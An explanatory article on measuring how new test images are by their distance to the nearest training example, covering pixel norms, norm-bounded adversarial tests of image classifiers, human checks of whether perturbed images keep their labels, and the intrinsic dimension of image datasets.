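# Distance to the nearest training example as a test of whether inputs are new

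## Images as points and the distance to the nearest training example

The nearest-training distance of an image is the distance between that image and the closest picture in a classifier's training set. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. The training set consists of the labelled pictures from which its developers built it. Researchers who test classifiers want pictures that are new to the program, because it may label a training picture correctly simply because it has memorized the answer. As a simple check for newness, they can compare the test image with every training image, pixel by pixel, and keep the smallest difference. Interpreting that number is harder, and depends first on how one measures the difference between two images.

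### From a picture to a point

A computer stores a picture as a grid of whole numbers from 0 to 255. A grey picture has one number per pixel, with 0 for black and 255 for white, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Dividing each number by 255 puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and writing the grid out row by row turns it into one list. A digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals, measures 28 by 28 pixels and becomes a list of 784 numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, measures 32 by 32 pixels with three numbers per pixel and becomes a list of 3,072.

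Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 784 fix a point in a space of 784 dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but the same distance formulas apply. Every MNIST digit is a point in this space, and so is every possible 28 by 28 square of static.

### Classifiers, held-out images and generative models

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) tell students in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, that there is no obvious way to write rules by hand for recognising a cat. Developers instead collect labelled images and adjust a neural network's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. For each image, the finished network gives a confidence for every class, and its answer is the class with the highest confidence.

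A classifier's score on its training images is weak evidence of how well it will do on other images. The slides illustrate this with the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. Each training image is its own nearest neighbour, so this classifier is always right on the training set, even if it does badly on other images. Developers therefore test classifiers on held-out images, which come from the same source as the training set but are not used in training. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

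"The same source" can be described mathematically as a data distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible image. Nobody can write down this distribution for handwritten digits, but a dataset is a sample from it. A generative model uses such a sample to produce new images that look as though they came from the same distribution. *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) uses a type of generative model called a generative adversarial network, in which one network turns random numbers into images and a second is trained to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both. A conditional version also takes a label as input, so a tester can request a 7 and will usually get one.

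### Four ways to measure a change

To compare two images, subtract one list of numbers from the other. The result is a list of differences, one for each position, and a norm boils that list down to a single size. Work on image classifiers uses four measures:

- l0 is the number of positions at which the images differ.
- l1 is the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs.
- l2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
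- l-infinity is the largest single difference.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula, in which v is the list of differences:

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 or 2 gives l1 or l2. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limit is l-infinity.

Unlike the others, l0 is a count and not a true norm, although people call it one. Doubling a change must double its norm, according to *Linear Algebra*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning. But if a pixel changes by 0.2 in one version of an image and by 0.4 in another, the count of altered pixels is 1 both times. In colour images, l0 also depends on what is counted. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs, so the largest possible l0 between two CIFAR-10 images is 1,024 by their convention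 and 3,072 if each colour value is counted separately.

*Feature Squeezing* (2017) notes that l0 counts the altered pixels but doesn't measure how much they changed, that a limit on l-infinity still lets every pixel change by up to that limit, and that l2 can stay small when many pixels each change slightly.

### A brighter digit and a single speck

Suppose we make two altered versions of an MNIST digit. In one, every pixel becomes brighter by 0.1. In the other, only one background pixel changes, from black to white.

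| Change to the digit | l0 | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel brighter by 0.1 | 784 | 78.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the brighter digit, the 784 differences of 0.1 add up to 78.4. Their squares are 0.01 each and add up to 7.84, whose square root is 2.8. (A pixel that is already white can't be made brighter, but lowering it by 0.1 instead gives the same figures, since all four measures ignore the sign.) The speck has a single difference of size 1, so every formula gives 1.

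The brightening is the smaller change under l-infinity, by a factor of ten. The speck is smaller under the other three norms, by a factor of nearly three under l2, 78 under l1 and 784 under l0. A person would read the same digit in both versions, so human eyesight does not settle which change is smaller.

The choice of norm matters in practice because many tests of classifiers use norm-bounded perturbations, which are changes to an image's pixels whose size under a chosen norm stays within a fixed limit. This limit is called the radius and is usually written epsilon. A radius of 0.1 under l-infinity, a value like those commonly used for MNIST, includes the brighter digit but excludes the speck, while a radius of 1 under l2 does the opposite.

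These two changes are the extreme cases. Course notes from the University of British Columbia give the inequalities relating the norms. For a list of n numbers, the l2 norm is at least the l-infinity norm and at most √n times it, while the l1 norm is at most n times the l-infinity norm. The speck has the smallest l1 and l2 norms possible for its l-infinity norm, and the brightening has the largest, with an l2 norm √784, or 28, times its l-infinity norm.

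An l2 distance therefore means very little unless we know how many numbers each image has, and it can't be compared between collections whose images differ in size. Adding 0.1 to every number in a CIFAR-10 image moves it an l2 distance of about 5.5. The same change moves a 512 by 512 colour photograph, the size that Dunn and colleagues work with, about 89. The l-infinity distance is 0.1 in both cases.

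Distances also depend on the scale used for pixel values. Carlini and Wagner warn that their figures assume values between 0 and 1, so turning a greyscale pixel from fully on to fully off is a change of 1.0, not 255. Real image files hold whole numbers, so they can't exactly store a brightening of 0.1, which is 25.5 steps on the scale of 255. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distances between the whole-number images for this sort of reason, though half a step makes no difference to comparisons as coarse as the ones here.

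Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, report no consensus on which norm is best and suspect that it depends on the problem. Carlini and Wagner say that no distance metric perfectly matches human judgement of similarity, and they decline to name a best one.

### The nearest training image

With a norm in hand, the nearest-training distance is short to define. Call the test image x and the training set T. Then

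d(x) = the minimum of ‖x − t‖ over all images t in T.

To compute this distance, the tester subtracts each training image from the input, takes the norm of each difference and keeps the smallest value. A nearest-neighbour classifier runs the same search but uses the label of the nearest image instead of the distance. For one CIFAR-10 image, the search takes 50,000 comparisons of 3,072 numbers each, or about 154 million subtractions, which a modern computer can do easily.

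Under all four measures, the distance is zero exactly when the training set contains an identical image. Adding training images can lower the distance or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it, so the distance reflects the size of the training set as well as the test image. The search covers every training image regardless of its label, so the nearest neighbour of a sloppy 4 may well be a 9.

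The nearest image can also change with the norm. If the training set holds only the brighter digit and the digit with the speck, and the test image is the unaltered original, its nearest neighbour is the brighter digit under l-infinity, at a distance of 0.1, and the digit with the speck under the other three measures, at a distance of 1. A distance to the nearest training example is therefore incomplete without a named norm, and the four distances for one test image may be to four different training images.

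### Why testers stay close to labelled images

Computers can easily produce images from all over the space, but testers have mostly not tried classifiers on them because of the test oracle problem. A test oracle is whatever decides if a program has passed a test. A program that sorts numbers is easy to check because the tester can see whether the output is in order. To check a classifier, the tester needs the correct label of the test image, and a new image does not come with one. Dunn and colleagues observe that if a program could already give the correct label for any image, there would be no need to train a classifier.

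People can supply labels, but that is slow and costs money. Another approach is to run several classifiers on the same image and treat disagreement as a sign of a fault. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) lists the problems with this approach. It misses mistakes that all the classifiers make, and it sometimes flags inputs that the classifier being tested handled correctly. It also needs several accurate classifiers for the same task, which may not exist, or may contain the same errors if the same experts built them.

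Testers usually get a label for a new image by starting from one whose label is known, called the seed, and changing it so slightly that the label surely still holds. They then check whether the classifier's answer changes. Sun and colleagues write this as a rule that a new input passes if some correctly labelled image lies within a distance b of it and the classifier gives both the same label. They call the rule a pragmatic compromise, which seems fair. Some labelled image lies within b exactly when the distance to the nearest labelled image is at most b, so the distance that measures how new an image is also determines whether a nearby label is available for testing it. An image farther from everything labelled might reveal more about the classifier, but there are weaker grounds for saying what its correct label is.

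Dunn and colleagues (2021) point out that tests within epsilon of labelled images under l-infinity can expose only faults in which the classifier's answer changes although no pixel value has changed by more than epsilon. A classifier that distinguishes castles from palaces by the clouds in the picture could pass every such test. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by much the same team, drops the limit and accepts any recognisable image that the classifier gets wrong. Because the team can then no longer take the label from a nearby labelled image, they use the label they requested from a conditional generative model and pay people to check a sample of the results.

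### Three questions for one number

When test images come from a generative model, testers have to show that the images are new, and the obvious measure is the distance to the nearest training example. Dunn and colleagues computed it for ten generated digits in the 2019 paper. But testers may be using it to answer any of three questions.

A generative model can memorise its training set and reproduce images from it, perhaps slightly altered. A distance at or near zero between a generated image and its nearest training example would show that the image is such a copy.

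To check whether an image is a small perturbation of a known image, the tester compares the distance between them with a radius under the same norm. The tester has to choose the right set of known images, because seeds commonly come from the held-out images, and a tiny change to a held-out image may still be far from everything in the training set.

People usually care most about whether an image is a new kind of input, meaning that it shows something the training images do not, but this is the question pixel distance is least suited to answer. Li and colleagues show their students three altered copies of a portrait, one with parts blocked out, one shifted by one pixel, and one tinted. All three are the same pixel distance from the original.

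## What a limit on pixel change assumes

Norm-bounded tests rely on pixel distance for their labels, although it is a poor guide to what an image shows. The tester changes a labelled image by at most epsilon and assumes that the old label still holds. This assumption is true when epsilon is tiny but false when it is large, since an l-infinity limit of 1 lets the tester turn any picture into any other. The usefulness of these tests therefore depends on the size of epsilon that researchers use.

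### Searching for a changed label

Call the classifier f, and let x be an image that it labels correctly. A norm-bounded test is a search for an image x′ that meets two conditions:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The images that meet the distance condition make up the ball of radius ε around x. Under l-infinity the ball is a cube, because each pixel value can change by up to ε independently of the others. If the search succeeds, x′ is an adversarial example. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, use the fuller name "sensitivity adversarial example", because the classifier is sensitive to a change it should ignore.

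Attackers can't try every image in a ball, so they use the network's calculations to guide the search. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, projected gradient descent, for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball and works out, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss, a number that grows as confidence in the correct class falls. The attacker then moves every value one small step in the direction that increases the loss, and moves any value that is now more than ε from the original back to that limit. This process repeats from the new point. Bartoldson and colleagues used 10 rounds to make training images and 40 to measure most of their results.

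The norms came into use with different attacks. Szegedy and colleagues, whose 2013 paper started this line of research, looked for the smallest l2 change that would make a network choose a given wrong class. In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues changed every pixel value by the same amount in a single step, for which l-infinity is the natural measure. Madry and colleagues later repeated the step many times. Papernot and colleagues (2015) made large changes to a few pixels and counted them with l0. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks for l0, l2 and l-infinity, and Chen and colleagues (2017) designed one for l1.

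RobustBench, a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, uses the usual radii for colour images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists these as 8/255 under l-infinity or 0.5 under l2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under l-infinity for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A radius of 8/255, or about 0.031, lets each red, green and blue value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. An l2 radius of 0.5 lets all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image move by just over 2 steps each, or a single value move by 127.

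Researchers agree less about the radius for MNIST. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, use an l-infinity radius of 0.1, while Tramèr and colleagues examine classifiers built to withstand 0.3 or 0.4. A change of 0.1 turns a black background pixel very dark grey, and a change of 0.4 takes it almost halfway to white.

### Training images, test images and certificates

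Researchers draw these balls around two different sets of images. In adversarial training, the developer draws them around the training images and adjusts the network to do well on the worst image in each ball:

minimise, over f, the average over training pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum, over x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, of loss(f(x′), y) ]

Here y is the recorded label of x. Finding the worst image exactly is too hard, so developers run an attack and train on the image it finds. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that with a 10-step attack, each round of training takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary round.

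To evaluate the finished network, testers draw the balls around held-out images instead. A network's robust accuracy is the share of these images that it labels correctly throughout the ball. Good results around training images don't guarantee good results around held-out ones. One network that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 withstood their attack on about 93% of training images but only 44% of test images.

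How new a perturbed image is also depends on which image was perturbed. A perturbed training image is always within ε of the training set, whereas a perturbed test image is as far from the training set as the original test image was, to within ε.

An attack can find a failure but can't prove that there is none, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate does prove it, by showing mathematically that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the ball. Attacks therefore give an upper limit on robust accuracy and certificates a lower one. RobustBench includes a small network from 2020 for which certificates cover 32.24% of the CIFAR-10 test images and attacks fail on 32.64%, which leaves very little room for doubt about the true figure. (The same network gets only 44.73% of unaltered images right.)

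### From a changed answer to a wrong answer

When an attack succeeds, testers conclude that the classifier has made a mistake. Written out, their argument is:

1. Every image in the ball around x has the same true label as x.
2. The classifier labels x correctly but gives a different label to x′, which is in the ball.
3. Therefore the classifier's label for x′ is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the tester can confirm what the classifier did by running it. But no program can confirm that every image in the ball has the same true label, because the true label is the one people would give, and nobody has looked at more than a handful of the images in any ball.

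If an image in the ball shows something different from the original, the test marks a classifier wrong for changing its answer accordingly and right for keeping the old answer, which is now a mislabel. Tramèr and colleagues call an image that is mislabelled in this way an invariance adversarial example. An ordinary norm-bounded test cannot find one because it checks only for changed answers.

### Distances between classes

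One reason to accept the assumption is that images of different classes seem to be much farther apart than the usual radii. For each training and test image in four datasets, Yang and colleagues measured the l-infinity distance to the closest training image with a different label. The table gives the smallest distance for each dataset, separately for training and test images. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet photographs into nine classes.

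| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

Yang and colleagues first had to remove a few bad examples. In SVHN, one picture appears twice with different labels, which would make the smallest distance zero, and another pair includes an obvious labelling mistake. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicated pictures, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other very noisy images. Removing so few examples from datasets of this size seems reasonable.

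Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness*, searched the CIFAR-10 training and test images together and found the same minimum distance between images of different classes, 0.212. That is 54 steps out of 255, so balls around images of different classes don't overlap at the usual radius of 8 steps, or at any radius up to 27.

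Yang and colleagues prove that this much separation makes a perfect score possible. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and x′ is less than r from some cat, then x′ must be more than r from every image that is not a cat. Otherwise the cat and the other image would be less than 2r apart. A classifier that picks the class with the closest member will therefore label every image in the ball a cat. This classifier isn't practical, because it requires knowing every member of each class, including the test images. But it shows that the test never requires two different answers for the same image.

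They also trained ordinary neural networks to do this, but gave them access to the test images, which they admit was an unfair advantage. Under attack at the usual radii, these networks still gave the recorded label for 99.98% of the MNIST images, 99.90% of the SVHN images and 99.99% of the CIFAR-10 images.

### Why separation does not settle the labels

None of this shows that people would give the recorded label to every image in a ball. Yang and colleagues compared dataset images with one another, and almost none of the images in a ball are in any dataset. Even if no recorded 5 is near a particular 3, an image that people would read as a 5 could be very close to it.

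Tramèr and colleagues define the quantity that matters here. For an image x with label y, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes people see a different class:

ε*(x) = the minimum of ‖Δ‖ over changes Δ such that people give x + Δ a label other than y

ε*(x) is the size of the smallest change that turns x into an image of another class, leaving out changes that make the image unrecognisable. A limit of ε on pixel change assumes that no image within ε of x belongs to another class, which is true as long as ε is less than ε*(x). If a dataset contains an image of another class at a distance of 0.220 from x, then ε*(x) is at most 0.220, but it could be far smaller. Class separation therefore gives an upper limit on ε*(x), whereas defending the assumption requires a lower limit.

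Distances under l-infinity are also large because two separate handwritten digits nearly always have some pixel where one has ink and the other has background. A single such pixel pushes the distance towards 1. An image designed to resemble another class can stay close to x by using faint grey strokes. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large dataset of this kind might contain no such images.

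At the largest MNIST radius, 0.4, the separation figures conflict with the assumption. The closest two training digits of different classes are 0.737 apart, so the image halfway between them is about 0.37 from each. That image is within the radius of both digits, so it would need to have two true labels.

Yang and colleagues are somewhat careful about this. They say they measured the data, not the distribution behind it, and warn that curated benchmarks may give a false sense of security. Their main aim was to show that a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust on these datasets, and the separation figures support that if "robust" means keeping the recorded label.

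### Digits that change class inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues looked for images that break the assumption. They took 100 random MNIST test digits and searched for the closest image of a different class, after allowing for small shifts and rotations. They used the difference between the two images to decide what to change. For l0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and applied only some of the clusters, to create the new digit with as few changed pixels as possible. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5. For l-infinity, they used the full limit of 0.3 or 0.4. A member of the team also changed 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

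Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. The team counted a change as successful if at least 70% of people chose the same new label.

| How the team altered the digits | Limit on the change | Digits to which people gave a new label |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically, l0 | none fixed; successful changes averaged 25.9 pixels | 55% |
| Automatically, l-infinity | 0.3 | 21% |
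| By hand, l-infinity | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically, l-infinity | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, l-infinity | 0.4 | 88% |

Careless labeling can't explain these results, because everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two. At a radius of 0.4, the automatic method succeeded in changing the label 37% of the time, while a person with an image editor succeeded 88% of the time. The automatic method's failure to change a label is therefore weak evidence that the label can't be changed within that radius.

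The team then tried the digits on a network with a certificate. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, it would give the correct test label to every image within 0.4. The network gave the original label to 96% of the 100 automatically altered digits but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction has 60%). It agreed with people on 12% of the digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would keep its original answer, and that answer was wrong for most of the hand-altered digits.

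Robust networks did worse on these digits than an ordinary one. Among the digits that had changed class at a radius of 0.3, the ordinary network gave the new label to 33%, and a network adversarially trained at the same radius gave it to none. These percentages come from only about twenty digits, but the pattern was similar at 0.4. Networks trained with larger radii also agreed with people less often.

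For MNIST, the assumption fails at 0.3 and fails badly at 0.4. The study didn't include human judgments of digits altered by 0.1 or less, so the assumption may well hold at the smaller radius that Yang and colleagues use.

However, shrinking the radius also excludes changes that a classifier ought to ignore. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch in which a pineapple has replaced the bird, an l2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size is imperceptible. No single radius is right for both changes, because a test with a radius above 19 penalises a classifier for responding to the pineapple, while a test with a smaller radius excludes the noise.

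An ideal distance would put every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is as hard as classification itself, because a nearest-neighbour classifier that used it would never make a mistake.

### People and the usual CIFAR-10 radius

Handwritten digits are unusually easy to redraw with a few strokes, so the same may not be true of photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite two earlier results. Co and colleagues (2018) found that an l-infinity change of 16/255 can make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet class. Sharif and colleagues (2018) reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10 with changes of 25/255. But these changes are three or four times the usual radii.

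Bartoldson and colleagues tested the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255, using images that their own best network had misclassified. In April 2026 that network was still first on the RobustBench leaderboard for this radius, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. MeanSparse, a network from 2024, scores higher on AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of four attacks, at 75.28%, but falls to 73.10% against an attack adapted to it. An ordinary network classifies 94.78% of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack, and the network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%.

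Progress seems to have slowed. Bunzel wrote in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. He reports a best ImageNet result of 62.12% at 4/255, but this was measured with AutoAttack alone, and an adapted attack might lower it.

The network scored 73.71%, failing on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team classified the altered versions of those images and rated their confidence as high or low. GPT-4 also classified them. The three people then classified the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25% lower on the altered images, and at least 21% lower for each person. The team called an altered image valid if at least two of the four classifiers gave the recorded label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the images were invalid.

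For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, so the attack had evidently made those images look like that class. Most of the other invalid images were too ambiguous to recognise.

The study was small, and its raters were team members who knew what they were looking at. They also saw each altered image before its original, which may have helped them with the originals. The paper's headline estimate, that people would score 90.46% on the full test, depends on them getting all 7,371 other images right, which nobody checked. Part of the shortfall comes from images that the raters misread even unaltered. The 727 invalid images, about 7% of the test set, are better evidence. So at the usual radius the assumption holds for most test images, but the exceptions are too common to ignore when the best network fails on 26%.

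The exceptions may be rarer in tests of ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that images made by attacking a robust network fool people more easily than images made by attacking an ordinary one. An ordinary network changes its answer in response to patterns that mean nothing to people, so an attack can succeed without changing what people see in the image. If this is right, the test becomes less reliable as classifiers improve.

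Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid images from the test, which would raise their network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Their results also affect how to interpret the near-perfect networks of Yang and colleagues. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that people no longer recognise as a horse after a change of at most 8/255. A network must still label it a horse to get a perfect score on the standard test.

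## How much of the input space small perturbations reach

Even if every image in a ball keeps its label, a norm-bounded test covers only the images inside that ball. Dunn and colleagues (2019) say that norm-bounded examples "occupy a vanishingly small fraction" of potential adversarial inputs, meaning recognisable images that the classifier gets wrong. They don't calculate the fraction, and nobody knows how many recognisable images there are. But the fraction of all possible images that the balls contain is easy to calculate.

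### The volume of the balls

When pixel values run from 0 to 1, the possible images fill a cube whose sides have length 1, so its volume is also 1. The l-infinity ball of radius ε around an image is a smaller cube with sides of length 2ε. For an MNIST digit at a radius of 0.3, the smaller cube has a volume of 0.6⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. There are 60,000 training digits, so their balls together fill at most

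60,000 × 0.6⁷⁸⁴ ≈ 10⁻¹⁶⁹

of the pixel cube. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 at the usual radius of 8/255, the limit is

50,000 × (16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹.

These are upper limits for two reasons. Adding up the volumes counts any overlap between balls more than once, and it includes the parts of the balls that lie outside the pixel cube. For example, a black pixel can't get any darker, so its range is 0.3, not 0.6.

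Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, calculate how much of each ball lies inside the cube. For each pixel they take the range from the larger of x − ε and 0 to the smaller of x + ε and 1, then multiply the lengths of these ranges together. MNIST digits are mostly black and white, so the typical ball's volume falls from 2⁻⁵⁷⁷ to 2⁻¹²⁹⁷, or about 10⁻³⁹⁰, when only the part inside the cube is counted. CIFAR-10 photographs have fewer pixel values near 0 or 1, so the volume falls only from 2⁻¹²²⁷⁰ to 2⁻¹²³⁵⁴.

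### Why volume is a poor measure

Almost all images in the pixel cube are static. Choosing every pixel value at random would practically never produce a picture of anything. No user will submit such an image to a classifier, and it has no correct label. The calculation therefore compares the balls with a space that consists almost entirely of images hardly anyone cares about.

The limit also depends very little on how good the test is. For CIFAR-10, it would rise from 10⁻³⁶⁸⁹ to 10⁻³⁶⁸² with a trillion training photographs instead of 50,000.

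A larger volume does not necessarily help an attacker, either. Ding and colleagues ran attacks that could leave the pixel cube, for example by making a black pixel "darker than black". This restored each MNIST ball to its full size, typically 2⁷²⁰ times the volume available before, but the network's robust accuracy stayed at 95.1%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell only from 43.2% to 43.0%. They concluded that differences in volume did not explain why some datasets were harder to defend than others.

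### The dimension of natural images

A better comparison would be with the images that people might submit. Handwritten 7s vary in slant, stroke thickness, bar length and other ways. If they varied in only two ways, the possible 7s would form a curved sheet in the 784-dimensional space, and each additional way would add a dimension. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a surface of this kind, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. They call this the manifold hypothesis, and the number of dimensions of the surface is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

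Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated this number from the distances between images. On a line, doubling the distance from a point takes in twice as many neighbours. On a sheet it takes in four times as many, and on an m-dimensional surface 2ᵐ times as many. If T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ are the l2 distances from an image to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

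m = 1 / ( the average of log(Tₖ / Tⱼ) over all images and all j < k ).

| Dataset | Numbers per image | Estimate from 3 neighbours | Estimate from 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

To check the method, the team used a generative adversarial network that makes pictures from 128 numbers and fixed all but 10 of them. The estimate for pictures of one dog breed was around 10, as expected.

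The exact figures are less reliable. Changing the number of neighbours can double or nearly double them, and the method assumes that images are evenly spread within each small neighbourhood. *3L-D* (2026), which introduces a dataset of low-light photographs, notes that its estimators tend to give too low a dimension when the true one is high, and it relies on comparisons between estimates instead of their absolute values. The images may also not lie on a single surface. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes real data as often lying on several separate surfaces with different dimensions, and Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025) report in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* that the local dimension varies a lot with what an image shows. But even if the true figure for CIFAR-10 were ten times the estimate, it would be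 a small part of the 3,072 input dimensions.

A 26-dimensional surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions has no volume, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness has none. If natural images lay exactly on such a surface, testing every one of them would cover 0% of the pixel cube's volume.

### Coverage of natural images and of changes

We could also measure the share of natural images the balls contain, rather than their volume. This share is the probability that a new image from the same source lies within ε of some training image, and testers can estimate it by measuring how far held-out images are from the training set. Collecting more data raises this share slowly because of the images' intrinsic dimension, the number of independent ways they vary. If that number is 26 for CIFAR-10 photographs, halving the typical distance to the nearest training image would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million,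 times as many training images.

Another option is to count the ways an image can change while keeping its class, and work out what share of them a norm-bounded test includes. A new background, a turned head or a different time of day all change many pixels by more than 8/255, so a test with that limit excludes them. But there is no agreed list of possible changes, so the share has no definite value, and claims about it have to rest on examples.

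Some of the examples are small changes of a kind that the developer didn't train for. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) cites measurements by Schott and colleagues of an MNIST network that Madry and colleagues had trained against l-infinity changes. The network's accuracy fell to 35% under l2 attacks and to zero under l0 attacks. *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier* (Hagai and Weiss, 2024) tests a CIFAR-10 network from RobustBench that had been trained against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255. Its robust accuracy was below 5% when attacked within the smallest l2 ball that encloses the l-infinity ball. Hagai and Weiss call these perturbations only slightly different from the ones in training, which is debatable. The enclosing ball has a radius of about 1.74, enough to turn one pixel from black to white, or to change the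 whole picture in a pattern that people don't notice.

### A dataset and a property of all inputs

The claim that small perturbations cover very little can be a claim about a dataset or about a property, and people often run the two together. The balls around a finite set of images cover little. But developers of robust classifiers want something broader, namely that no change of size ε matters around any natural image, including all the images that nobody has collected. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe the region this involves as a tube. If M is the surface of natural images, the tube consists of every point within ε of M:

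M^ε = { x : ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε for some y in M }

They prove that balls of the same radius around n training images fill only a limited share of this tube. Under l2,

share filled ≤ n · (εᵏ / V) · π^(k/2) · Γ((d − k)/2 + 1) / Γ(d/2 + 1),

where d is the number of pixel values, k is the dimension of M, V is the size of M (its length if k is 1, its area if k is 2) and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The formula requires ε to be small enough that the tube doesn't run into itself. For a fixed number of training images, the limit goes to zero as the gap between d and k grows.

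In their example of a flat surface, the training images form a regular grid, spaced closely enough that the balls cover the whole surface and so contain every natural image. By their formula, with k = 13 and d = 784 (roughly the figures for MNIST), the balls fill at most about 5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the tube, so they contain hardly any of the slightly altered images.

This happens because a high-dimensional tube has nearly all its volume near its outer edge. In this example, over 99.9% of the volume is more than 0.99ε from the surface. A point that far out is within ε of a training image only if the image is within about 0.14ε of the place on the surface nearest the point. Very few points meet that condition in all 13 dimensions.

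Khoury and Hadfield-Menell correctly conclude that high accuracy inside the balls doesn't imply high accuracy in the tube, but a classifier may still do well in the rest of the tube. Their proofs show that a nearest-neighbour classifier can get the whole tube right with training images twice as far apart as those needed by a method that is only guaranteed to be right inside the balls. In a case with two flat, parallel classes, the second method needs at least 2^(k/2) times as many training images, or about 90 times as many when k is 13. Finding out how a neural network behaves between the balls requires testing it.

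Testers estimate a network's robustness by sampling. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) defines robustness over the whole distribution of inputs and labels, and estimates it from test images drawn from that distribution. If a tester draws 10,000 images independently and finds that a network withstands an attack on 70% of them, the share for the whole distribution is very likely within one percentage point of that. The accuracy of the estimate doesn't depend on how much of the input space the small perturbations around those images fill, just as a pollster doesn't need to interview most of a country. But the estimate holds only for images from the same source and for the attack that the tester used.

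### The blind-spot experiments

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, looked for gaps between the training images. They call an image a blind spot if it is far from the training data, people recognise it and the classifier labels it correctly, but a small change will make the classifier fail. A blind spot is not itself an adversarial example, but there is one close by.

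They decided against pixel distance, which they say doesn't reflect how natural images are related, and used a feature distance. A neural network turns an image into a list of internal numbers, called features, on its way to an answer. The team computed the features h(x) of a test image, found the five training images with the closest features, and averaged the five distances:

D(x) = (1/5) · the sum of ‖h(x) − h(tᵢ)‖₂ over the five nearest training images tᵢ

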